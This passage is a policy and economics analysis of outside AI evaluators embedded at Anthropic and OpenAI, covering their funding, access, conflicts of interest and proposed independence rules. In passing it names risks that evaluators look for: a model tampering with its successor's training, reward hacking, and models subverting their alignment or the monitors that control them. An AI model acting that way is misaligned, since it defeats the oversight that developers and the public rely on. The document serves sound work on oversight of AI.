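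Evaluators want to work inside developers because testing a finished model can miss much of the danger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do harm while only the developer's staff were using it, such as by tampering with the training of its successor. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and an outsider can't check those by prompting the model.

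In September 2026, the heads of both companies promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. The arrangements that followed differ a good deal.

### Anthropic's consultancy and two nonprofits

Anthropic first chose Accenture, a publicly traded consultancy. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes red-teaming the models (attacking them to find weaknesses), assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least \$1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

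Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays for the evaluations directly, although the company says pooled or government funding would be better but does not exist yet. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Accenture therefore evaluates a company that both pays and supplies it. It also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so an alarming report about Claude could hurt its main business. But ordinary faults in Claude Code would hurt Accenture too, so it has a reason to want them found. In Prendergast's terms, Accenture benefits much more from an accurate evaluation when it would bear the harm than when the public would.

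In October, Anthropic gave similar access to six METR employees. They have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, and Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. METR had less protection when it reviewed Anthropic's risk estimate in July, because Anthropic could have blocked the review. METR's policy is still to take no fee. The six employees are about a sixth of the staff it reported in September.

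Anthropic's third evaluator is SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological dangers. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, used SecureBio's test of virology skills on GPT-5. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, which would have an unusual motive to be diligent because it has already been the victim of a developer's mistakes.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its programme on November 16, 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and includes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

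The terms for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, are unusually clear because it published them. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and temporary workspace. From early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier runs. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

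Each Transluce employee who takes part also needs OpenAI's approval. OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are reasonable grounds, but this power matters more than it would if Transluce had a contract with bonuses. When pay can't reward diligence, diligence depends on who does the work, so a developer could weaken the search just by keeping out the most skeptical researchers.

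Apollo Research plans a longer pilot, described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It will send six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the systems that control them. They will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

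Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage in July, and it has done joint research with OpenAI on training models not to scheme. It may therefore have to judge methods that it helped to study, though its part in the research was to look for their weaknesses. Apollo also offers a monitoring product called Watcher, so it gains if developers' own monitoring looks poor. This could make it search harder or exaggerate what it finds. If OpenAI became a customer, Apollo would have the opposite temptation.

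METR plans two assessments at OpenAI, according to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In the first, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. In the second, which is only provisionally agreed, METR would test OpenAI's monitoring again.

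Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. At OpenAI, Goodfire will use its own software to monitor and debug training. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than \$5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

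| Evaluator and developer | Kind of organisation | What the developer provides | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Listed consultancy | Direct funding and access | Attacking models, assessing alignment, testing safeguards |
| METR at Anthropic | Nonprofit | Equipment, workspace and access, but no fee | Assessing risk |
| METR at OpenAI | Nonprofit | Access to one large training run, but no fee | Finding missed misbehaviour |
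| Transluce at OpenAI | Nonprofit | Computing, devices and workspace, but no fee | Reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Research group with a monitoring product | Access, computing and staff support | Testing whether models subvert control |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Start-up | Access to internal resources | Monitoring and debugging training |

Apollo or Goodfire could accept OpenAI's usual offer of payment without earning more for a favorable report, but the payment gives them no reason to work harder.

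Goodfire needs such a reason less than the others do. If it tells OpenAI's researchers that a reward in training is teaching a model to cheat, they can change the reward and see whether the cheating stops. They then know whether the advice was good, and can stop taking Goodfire's advice if it wasn't. Anthropic can partly check Accenture's red-teaming too, by repeating an attack. Nobody can run a similar test on a verdict that a model has never attempted subversion, so hidden effort is a bigger problem for Apollo and METR.

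### What a commercial tester can offer

A commercial tester's most obvious advantage is capital. Accenture alone expects to invest \$1 billion, which comes to at least \$200 million a year. If an evaluator cost \$500,000 a year including computing, that would pay for 400 people, more than ten times METR's staff. The \$71 million pledged to METR is a lot for a nonprofit but about a fourteenth of Accenture's total.

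A firm can make up for some lack of enthusiasm among its staff by sending more of them. If commitment to the mission raises output by about half, as in Carpenter and Gong's experiment, three indifferent evaluators from a firm could match two committed ones from a nonprofit. This works well when the task is to run a long list of tests or read a fixed number of transcripts, but badly when the danger can only be found by following an odd lead that none of the indifferent evaluators would bother with.

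A large firm can also bring security staff, formal training and established routines for handling confidential material. Consultants commonly record their hours and have a senior colleague review their work, which would give an outside reviewer records to check. Anthropic also expects to benefit from Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI. That knowledge should help Accenture find faults that ordinary customers would run into, though it is less obviously useful for finding a model that hides its intentions.

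Anthropic wants evaluators that are financially independent of it and hold no equity in it. Accenture is in some ways well placed to meet the first condition, because it has tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue and could survive losing Anthropic's business, whereas a small firm might have no other large client. But the partners and staff at Faculty who run the project would decide how hard to search, and they may depend on the project for most of their work.

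Accenture also has a reputation to protect with thousands of other clients. In the invented case from earlier sections, careful work costs an extra \$40,000 and lowers the chance that the evaluator misses a danger by 5 percentage points. Suppose that one missed danger in ten later comes to light and that people blame the evaluator. Routine work then raises the chance of a scandal by half a percentage point, so a firm that cares only about money will work carefully if a scandal would cost it at least

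$$\frac{\$40{,}000}{0.05 \times 0.1} = \$8\text{ million}.$$

Accenture could plausibly lose that much if a few clients cancelled contracts, but a firm worth \$2 million would close first. If the danger is a hundred times rarer, though, a scandal has to cost \$800 million, and even a giant consultancy might take the risk. A valuable brand therefore helps most with faults that are fairly common and traceable to the evaluator.

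### How a firm can profit from doing less

Protecting a brand can also push a firm towards cautious, conventional work, because if something goes wrong, the usual procedure is easier to defend than an unusual idea that used up the budget. Accenture's clients may see a long report and a recognised method as proof of quality, even if a less conventional approach would have a better chance of finding a new danger.

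When an evaluation firm is paid a flat fee, its owners keep whatever it saves. Suppose a developer pays a firm \$5 million for ten experienced researchers who cost \$500,000 each. The firm could replace five of them with recent graduates who cost \$200,000 each and save \$1.5 million. The developer might notice, but the public would see only that ten people had worked inside the company. Embedding evaluators in a company makes their attendance easy to check but doesn't show how able or attentive they are.

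A nonprofit could make the same substitution despite the ban on distributing profit, though its director may have a better motive. She could spend the \$1.5 million on another investigation that she considers more important. That may be a good decision, but people who rely on the first investigation would still get less than they expected.

Commercial testers also have other business to protect. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest \$2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that Accenture's shares rose 7 percent in after-hours trading when the companies announced the partnership, so investors evidently thought it would be good for Accenture's business. A harsh verdict could endanger the rest of the five-year programme and might also worry the clients Accenture advises on using Claude. A firm in this position is fully independent only if it can do without the developer as both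 a customer and a supplier.

Some of these interests favour diligence. Accenture is investing its own money, and the capacity it builds will be more valuable if it can later sell evaluations to other developers. A record of finding real problems would help it with buyers who want a serious test, such as insurers or governments, though a record of quick approvals would help more with buyers who mainly want a certificate.

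### Nonprofits with a mission but little money

People who join Transluce or METR usually know the organisation's purpose. Transluce says its purpose is to steer AI's development in the public interest, and it publishes much of its research. This should attract researchers who want to find problems even if nobody ever notices their effort. A consultancy can attract such people too, particularly to a specialist unit like Faculty, but it can also assign them to other clients or staff an evaluation with people who would have preferred a different project.

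Like METR, Transluce protects itself by refusing a fee, but OpenAI still chose it and decides how much it may see.

Free computing should make Transluce more thorough, as free tokens probably do for METR. A commercial tester that paid for computing out of a fixed fee would be tempted to run fewer tests, but a developer could easily prevent this by supplying the computing separately from the fee.

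The nonprofits' main weakness is their small size. Apollo's pilot amounts to 24 person-months of work if all six people stay for four months, and Transluce has six weeks. A motivated researcher can do more in that time than an indifferent one, but still can't read millions of transcripts. METR has to divide its staff among the two developers and its own research. If it takes on every investigation that seems important, it may do each one less well.

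Nonprofits also need donors, and access from the companies they criticise. The need for access can put pressure on an evaluator even if the company doesn't pay it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the fuller assessment.

Nonprofits and firms differ less than their legal status suggests. Transluce, a nonprofit, also has a product, Docent, which helps people analyse the behaviour of AI agents. Goodfire, a company, apparently refused a very large offer because it thought it could be more valuable in some other way. It may care about more than money, or its owners may expect the company to be worth more later.

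### The access they received

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing.

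Apollo's researchers can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They also can't publish information from such conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. A hint from an employee can still help Apollo decide where to look, but an employee who is worried about OpenAI is less likely to give one if Apollo must tell the company before they talk.

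In a reply quoted by NPR, OpenAI said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and OpenAI has a process for confirming what they learn informally.

The dispute over Apollo's access became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the entire assessment as covering "one part of one model's training." Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. OpenAI's original announcement had promised Apollo "selected" models, checkpoints and records in the first stage, which is consistent with either account. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo had already said that the pilot didn't meet Apollo's standards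 for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale think the pilot may be unable to reach a definite result.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned of this sort of outcome, saying that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give their findings little weight. Mowshowitz seems right to be glad that OpenAI voluntarily let in credible evaluators, and to agree that it has not kept its chief executive's promise of employee-like access.

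### Why disclosed limits don't reveal effort

The evaluators can at least tell readers about these restrictions. Excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 from its contracts for testing models before release show that the contracts' own terms were confidential, but in the new pilot Apollo can explain the conditions of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but can't object to a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something that Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can say so.

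Transluce controls what its report says, apart from redactions, and can say whether the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the oversight committee on the board of OpenAI's foundation will receive the complete report. Transluce will also document its conditions according to AEF-1, a standard for evaluators.

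A reader needs this information to judge how much to rely on a clean report. In the first section's example, one model in five was dangerous. A careful evaluator found the danger nine times out of ten, and a careless one found it once in ten. Now suppose the danger was equally likely to have arisen in any of five training stages, and an evaluator can detect it only by examining the stage where it arose.

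| What the evaluator can examine | Chance of danger after a careful clean report | Chance of danger after a careless clean report |
|---|---|---|
| All five stages | 2.4% | 18.4% |
| One stage | 17.0% | 19.7% |

If the evaluator discloses that it saw only one stage, readers know to use the second row. Without the disclosure, they might think the chance of danger had fallen to 2.4 percent when it was still 17 percent. But readers can't tell from the disclosure which column to use, because a careful evaluator and a careless one would describe the same restrictions in the same words.

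Restrictions may also reduce effort. If the evaluator can examine only one stage, a careful search prevents \$100,000 of harm on average instead of \$500,000. If the search still costs \$40,000, an evaluator motivated by outcomes has to weight other people's losses at 0.4, five times as much as before, to think it worthwhile. If the smaller search costs less, the weight needn't rise as much. Duty-motivated evaluators would still search the part they could see.

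Poor access also gives an idle evaluator an excuse. Apollo may search hard and still end with an inconclusive report because it couldn't see enough, but an evaluator that did little could publish the same conclusion and blame the developer. Transluce has promised to report what access it requested and which requests OpenAI refused. That would be better evidence of effort, especially if a request follows from something specific it found. Anyone can ask for everything on the first day, but a request for one particular checkpoint after a strange result suggests that somebody was reading the transcripts.

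Embedding evaluators could make their effort much more visible to the developer than to anyone else. Transluce's staff will use devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, so OpenAI could probably record which transcripts they opened and how many experiments they ran. These records would help show how much work an evaluator had done, but a company that wanted a reassuring verdict would have little reason to complain that she had stopped early. The oversight committee would have a better reason to examine them. It would need to keep them from managers whose work was under investigation, since an evaluator might avoid a sensitive lead if those managers could watch her follow it.

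### How to compare their results

Nobody has measured whether nonprofit or commercial evaluators find more dangers. Counting their published findings wouldn't settle this, because their tasks differ too much. Accenture tests safeguards and may find a successful attack in an afternoon, while Apollo looks for subversion that may not exist. If Accenture reported fifty problems and Apollo none, either could still have searched better.

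The evaluators' access also differs. METR has broad access at Anthropic but has to concentrate on one training run at OpenAI, so even METR's results at the two companies aren't directly comparable. Developers may also give the hardest questions to the evaluators they respect most. Simple averages would then make those evaluators look worse than they are, much as nursing homes that admitted healthier patients looked better than they were.

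Anthropic could make a fair comparison by asking METR and Accenture to examine identical copies of a monitoring system in which a third party had hidden some flaws. Both would need the same access, time and computing, and neither should know how many flaws there were. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, has made a similar point about the need for repeatable tests, as EconoTimes reports. If one evaluator would find 80 percent of the flaws and the other 30 percent, about a dozen flaws for each would usually be enough to show the difference. If the true rates were 60 and 45 percent, each would need about 170. (These numbers give an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result and assume that the flaws are independent.)

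Anthropic could use a trial like this to learn which of the two searches better for that kind of flaw. The trial would be much weaker evidence about the effect of legal form, because METR and Accenture also differ in size, experience and how they recruit. To separate that effect from the others, researchers would need many nonprofits and many firms doing the same work. A cheaper experiment would keep the organisation the same and change only how the developer pays it. For example, some Accenture teams could receive a fixed fee and others a fixed fee plus a bonus for each hidden flaw they found.

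## Future jobs, future access and donors as unwritten rewards

An evaluator on a fixed fee can still gain or lose from what it reports. The developer might later hire one of the evaluator's researchers or invite the team back to test the next model, and a donor might renew a grant or let it lapse. These unwritten rewards depend on the evaluator's conduct, although no contract mentions them.

Suppose an evaluator earns \$200,000 a year and hopes for a job at the developer that pays four times as much. Over three years, that job would pay her \$1.8 million more than her current one. If reporting a serious danger lowers her chance of getting it by 20 percentage points, the report costs her \$360,000 in expected pay.

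In the invented case from earlier sections, diligence cost an extra \$40,000 and raised the chance of a finding from 3 to 8 percent. Let $F$ be the value of her prospects after she reports a danger and $N$ their value after a clean report. If she always reports honestly, she will be diligent on a flat fee only if

$$m - c + 0.05\,(F - N) \ge 0,$$

where $m$ is her private satisfaction from careful work and $c$ is its cost. With $F - N$ at −\$360,000, diligence costs her another \$18,000 in lost prospects, so $m$ has to be worth \$58,000 instead of \$40,000.

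The hope of a job threatens her candour much more than her effort. Before she searches, she has only a small chance of finding anything that would upset the developer. Once she has found a danger, she can save the whole \$360,000 by leaving it out of the report. If the danger is a hundred times rarer, the effect on her effort falls to \$180, but the temptation to leave out a finding does not change.

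Her prospects can also encourage diligence. If other employers admire people who find dangers, $F$ may be higher than $N$. If a finding improved her prospects by \$800,000, she would be diligent even if she got no private satisfaction, just as she would be with a bounty of that size.

### Working for a reputation

Economists call the wish to impress future employers a career concern. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, modelled a manager whose performance is the sum of talent, effort and luck:

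$$y = \eta + a + \varepsilon.$$

Employers see $y$ but not its parts, and next year they will pay her according to how talented they think she is. If $\sigma_\eta^2$ is the variance of talent and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance of luck, each extra unit of performance raises their estimate of her talent by

$$\frac{\sigma_\eta^2}{\sigma_\eta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

Employers know that managers try to impress them, so they allow for the effort they expect when judging talent and aren't fooled on average. Managers work anyway, because employers would mistake any slacking for a lack of talent.

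If effort $a$ costs the evaluator $a^2/2$ and she cares as much about next year's pay as this year's, her effort equals the share of the variance in her performance that comes from talent rather than luck. The ideal effort would be 1. She chooses 0.5 when luck varies as much as talent, and 0.01 when the variance of luck is 99 times as large. If nobody ever learns how well she did, nobody can infer her talent from her performance, so she makes no effort.

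A reputation therefore has to be based on informative signals, just as a bonus does, but it can be based on some that a contract can't. No court would enforce a clause against sloppy work, but a colleague who thinks an evaluator was sloppy can decline to hire her.

Career concerns also weaken with experience. When luck and talent vary equally, a newcomer chooses effort of 0.5. After employers have watched her for eight years, one more result changes their opinion so little that the prospect of higher pay next year induces effort of only 0.1.

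Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) applied this theory to government agencies in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*. Officials rarely earn bonuses, and their agencies often have several missions. The paper shows that having several missions weakens career incentives, and that they weaken further when outsiders are unsure what the agency is trying to do. In a simple example where outsiders judge only an official's overall performance, each mission adds some luck of its own. With four missions instead of one, the fraction of performance that outsiders attribute to talent falls from one half to one fifth. When the mission is also unclear, a poor result in one area may only mean that the official was concentrating on another.

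AI evaluators can have unclear missions too. A team with six weeks inside a developer might examine dangerous abilities, safeguards, training or staff procedures. If it publishes a narrow question beforehand, outsiders can judge how well it answers. But if the developer chose the question, the team may gain a good reputation for work that doesn't address what it should have examined.

### What an audience can see

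Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* presents reputation as a safeguard. The company doesn't use anonymous raters, and argues that experts who have spent decades building a public name are harder to capture or pressure. This makes sense if other people can recognise a compromised judgment, as they would if a historian approved an absurd answer about a famous war. But if an evaluator misses a rare danger, her reputation probably won't suffer, because nobody may ever find out.

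Reputation can also draw effort away from the search. Suppose an audience judges an evaluator's talent by both the quality of her report and the results of her search. Luck affects the report about as much as talent does, but its variance in the search results is 99 times as large. If both kinds of effort are equally hard for her, she will choose effort of about 0.5 on the report and 0.005 on the search. She need not be cynical to do this, because people praise her for clear charts and a confident summary, while nobody comments on the extra week she spent on an approach that led nowhere.

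The public may respect an evaluator for exposing a danger, whereas a developer may prefer someone who reports it quietly. An embedded evaluator's most likely future employer may be the developer, which can see far more of her work than the public can. She could impress it by searching hard, telling its engineers everything and publishing very little, so career concerns would then make her more diligent but less open with the public.

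### Rating analysts and government lawyers

Career concerns can also distort ratings. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings relative to other agencies' ratings of the same companies. The researchers found no evidence that these analysts had inflated the ratings of other companies, so they don't seem to have been lenient in general.

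A company might have hired an analyst because she already thought well of it, even if she had not been trying to please it. Investors got a less reliable rating either way.

The revolving door had nearly the opposite effect in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, by deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015). They traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the regulator had tended to pursue their cases more aggressively, judging by measures such as the share of investors' losses recovered and whether the regulator sued the chief executive. These lawyers probably wanted to show how good they were. But the study also found some signs of favour-seeking among lawyers based in Washington.

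The difference probably comes from who is hiring and what they can observe. A company that hires the analyst who rated it has already benefited from a generous rating. A law firm wants someone who can win cases, and it can watch her do so against a capable opponent. The firm usually isn't the defendant, so her toughness doesn't hurt it and may bring it clients.

An AI evaluator who hopes to join the developer she is testing resembles the rating analyst. One who hopes for a post at a government institute or another evaluator is closer to the lawyer, but she has no opponent to expose weak work, and a model's passing a poor test doesn't reveal that the test was poor. Even developers need people who are good at finding faults, so a talented tester may get a job offer because she broke their safeguards. The hope of a job is more likely to distort judgments that embarrass the company and that its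 engineers can't check.

### What AEF-1 and the September letter require

The main attempt to set common rules comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations that Transluce founded and chairs. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the Forum issued its standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. METR staff contributed to it, so evaluators have helped write the rules for their own independence. Doctors and accountants did much the same early on, when few other people knew enough about the work.

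Under AEF-1, the developer of the system being tested must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A checklist covers whether staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor, and whether a competitor holds equity in the evaluator.

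AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September, goes further. It states that frontier developers should not own or govern the organisations they embed, or have any other significant commercial business with them. It also states that evaluators should refuse any payment "or other reward" that depends on their findings. More than 200 people have signed the letter, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

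Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business, since it was the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool when Anthropic chose it as an evaluator. Apollo might fail it if OpenAI bought its monitoring product.

The ban on contingent rewards covers a job offered in return for a favorable report, but in practice it will mostly apply to written offers. A manager can still refuse to hire an evaluator because of a critical report and give another reason.

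The letter also says that developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and that evaluators need funding that will continue even if they reach such conclusions. The Forum acknowledges that the list is incomplete and that somebody needs to codify and enforce such conditions.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman makes the strongest criticism of these rules in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), which argues that the same small group of donors and staff connects AI companies, charities and evaluators. Billionaires invest in the companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and people move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel about an environmental inspector with similar ties to BP and Shell, and objects to the structure rather than anyone's intentions.

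Bak-Coleman notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that AEF-1's question about employment covers only people who work for a developer at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left last month, or who has an offer for next month, can truthfully answer "no". Scientific journals also ask about the past. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

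Bak-Coleman gives examples of each gap. One researcher consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks, is listed as a contributor to GPT-4o's safety report, and later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation that covered GPT-4o. Another left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't show the earlier job. A recent job at a company may leave an evaluator with friends, shares or a grievance, as well as valuable knowledge of how the company works.

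The most serious example concerns METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Bak-Coleman, citing METR's own disclosures, reports that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, while the answer on simultaneous employment was still "no". Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR studied internal data over about 11 weeks while Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest sale of shares to the public ever. A job at Anthropic might therefore have been worth far more than its salary.

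It is hard to say which way the prospect of a job would have pushed the result. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which would alarm someone who worries about losing control of AI but appeal to an investor. A reader who learns of the discussions about a job therefore has reason to be careful with the estimate, but doesn't know whether to adjust it up or down.

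Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 restricts control of an evaluator by the developer being tested, but not by that developer's competitors. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which is working inside OpenAI and received investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still has the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the work. Bak-Coleman concedes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

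This example seems weaker than the one about job talks. An investor that competes with OpenAI has no obvious reason to want Goodfire to overlook OpenAI's faults, although it might like them exaggerated. OpenAI's engineers can also check much of Goodfire's advice. OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire is a greater concern. Other small companies might hope for a similar offer, as a researcher might hope for a job offer, and be careful not to spoil their chances.

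An evaluator can also get around the rules through family ties. In a parable by Bak-Coleman, a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and then starts an organisation that evaluates the company. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal the shares. An honest evaluator should still report them under the general duty to disclose conflicts, but that duty is easier to overlook than a direct question.

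### Donors with shares in the developers

Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce, however, discloses a good deal about its donors. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Anthropic employees gave 32 percent of its revenue in 2025 and OpenAI employees gave 6 percent. All the gifts were unrestricted and came from personal holdings, and Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves.

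Anthropic employees' ability to give presumably depends partly on the company's value. If trouble at Anthropic halved these gifts and nothing else changed, Transluce would lose 16 percent of its revenue. One critical report seems unlikely to do this much damage, and many of these donors may want Transluce to be critical. But Transluce's managers would know where the money came from, even if no donor ever said anything.

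Transluce has a different conflict when it evaluates OpenAI, because more than five times as much of its income came from Anthropic's employees as from OpenAI's. Its policy is to disclose money from a developer's immediate competitors and their staff when it publishes findings about a particular system. It counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave, so a gift from a founder who left last year with a large stake would not appear in the percentages. METR refuses gifts from employees of frontier companies, but that doesn't by itself exclude former employees or outside investors.

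Evaluators can't easily replace a donor they offend. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. The developers did 68 percent of these evaluations themselves. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources recurs among the funders of the outside evaluations more often than chance would explain. The study could count only disclosed funding, so it may have missed other ties.

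In Bak-Coleman's comparison with oil companies, the donors want reassurance. AI donors' motives are harder to infer, since the same person can own shares in an AI company and fund evaluators out of fear of the technology. Their influence could make evaluators too lenient or too eager to find a danger. Bak-Coleman would answer that the public still has little reason to trust the result, and that criticism is hard to dismiss, because people can't check a report that finds no danger and have to judge it partly by who paid for it.

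### The next invitation

An evaluator could refuse every job and gift from a developer and still need the developer's permission to examine its next model. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that needing this permission makes evaluators subordinate to the companies they are supposed to check. Bak-Coleman adds that AEF-1 can't deal with the pressure created by the need for future access.

Access is a more awkward problem than jobs because it can lead an evaluator with good motives to withhold findings. Suppose an evaluator expects to do ten more evaluations for a developer, each of which would prevent \$500,000 of harm on average. If an unwelcome report adds a 20 percent chance that the developer won't invite the evaluator back, publishing it reduces the harm the evaluator can expect to prevent in future by \$1 million. An evaluator who cares only about preventing harm would still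 publish a finding that prevents \$10 million of harm, but would leave out one that prevents \$500,000, believing that this served its mission.

The calculation assumes that nobody equally careful would take over the work, which evaluators may be too ready to believe. Someone motivated by duty would publish both findings, because she thinks an honest report is part of the job. An evaluator motivated by outcomes may therefore have good reason to search for dangers but be less reliable about reporting all of them.

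Under some proposals, developers would no longer choose who audits them next. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh propose that a federal body accredit auditors and assign them to audits, with funding from an opt-in industry fee. This resembles the reform in Gujarat, where factories could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. But because the fee is optional, a company might leave after an audit it disliked, unless it lost something by leaving.

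Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with the first money coming from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. This would make an evaluator less dependent on any one company. But if the companies also controlled the fund, it would do less to protect an evaluator whose findings embarrassed the whole industry, such as a flaw in a safety method that every developer uses.

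### Few experts and strict rules

When critics raised evaluators' social ties, AI companies replied that the field is small, which is also a reasonable reply to much of this criticism. Anthropic lists both expertise and independence among the things evaluators need, and the two often conflict.

Suppose the most capable evaluator available would find 80 percent of dangers and her replacement would find 50 percent. If she hopes for a job at the developer, replacing her gets more dangers reported only if that hope would make her miss or bury more than three eighths of those she would otherwise report. A strict rule excluding such evaluators could easily do more harm than the conflict of interest it prevents. But nobody can observe how many dangers she buries, and a public that distrusts her may ignore even her correct warnings.

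METR could also say that it disclosed the job talks voluntarily, since the checklist's question didn't require it. Critics know about many of these conflicts because the evaluators published them. An organisation that kept its conflicts private might look more independent than METR or Transluce, so it would be a mistake to punish disclosure more than secrecy.

Some rules fall between disclosure and exclusion. Bak-Coleman cites one from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which lets a panel member with ties to a relevant company, including one with a competing product, join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. Similarly, an evaluator in job talks with a developer could suggest where to look while someone else decided what the report concluded. This would protect the report's conclusions better than the search for problems,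 because the evaluator could still withhold her best idea.

### Rules that remove a reward

Disclosure changes how readers treat a report and may shame an evaluator into being more careful, but she can still hope for the same job with the developer. Other rules reduce what she stands to gain by pleasing the developer.

| Unwritten reward | Rule that reports it | Rule that removes or weakens it |
|---|---|---|
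| A job at the developer | Disclose job talks and recent employment | Bar job talks during the evaluation and for a period afterwards |
| The next evaluation | Disclose who chose the evaluator and on what terms | Let an outside body assign evaluators, or guarantee access for several years |
| Other business, or a buyout | Disclose customers, investors and offers | Bar developers from owning the evaluator or doing other significant business with it |
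| Gifts from people with shares in the developer | Publish their share of revenue | Refuse or cap such gifts |

AEF-1 mostly belongs in the middle column, except for its ban on control by the developer. The September letter has more content that belongs in the right column, particularly on ownership, other business and retaliation. Neither document does much about future jobs, although these may be the largest reward for an individual.

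The rules on the right weaken the incentives that an evaluator's motivation must overcome. In the example at the start of this section, barring the job would lower the private satisfaction needed for diligence from \$58,000 to \$40,000.

A ban on joining any AI company would go too far. It would put off able people who want a career in the field, as the posters in Zambia suggest, and would remove the kind of ambition that seems to have made government lawyers more aggressive. A narrower rule would forbid job talks with the developer under evaluation until a year after the report. Under that rule, the METR evaluator would have had to choose between the assessment and the talks with Anthropic, but could still have looked for work at any company the assessment didn't cover.

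## What growth did to rating agencies and may do to AI evaluation

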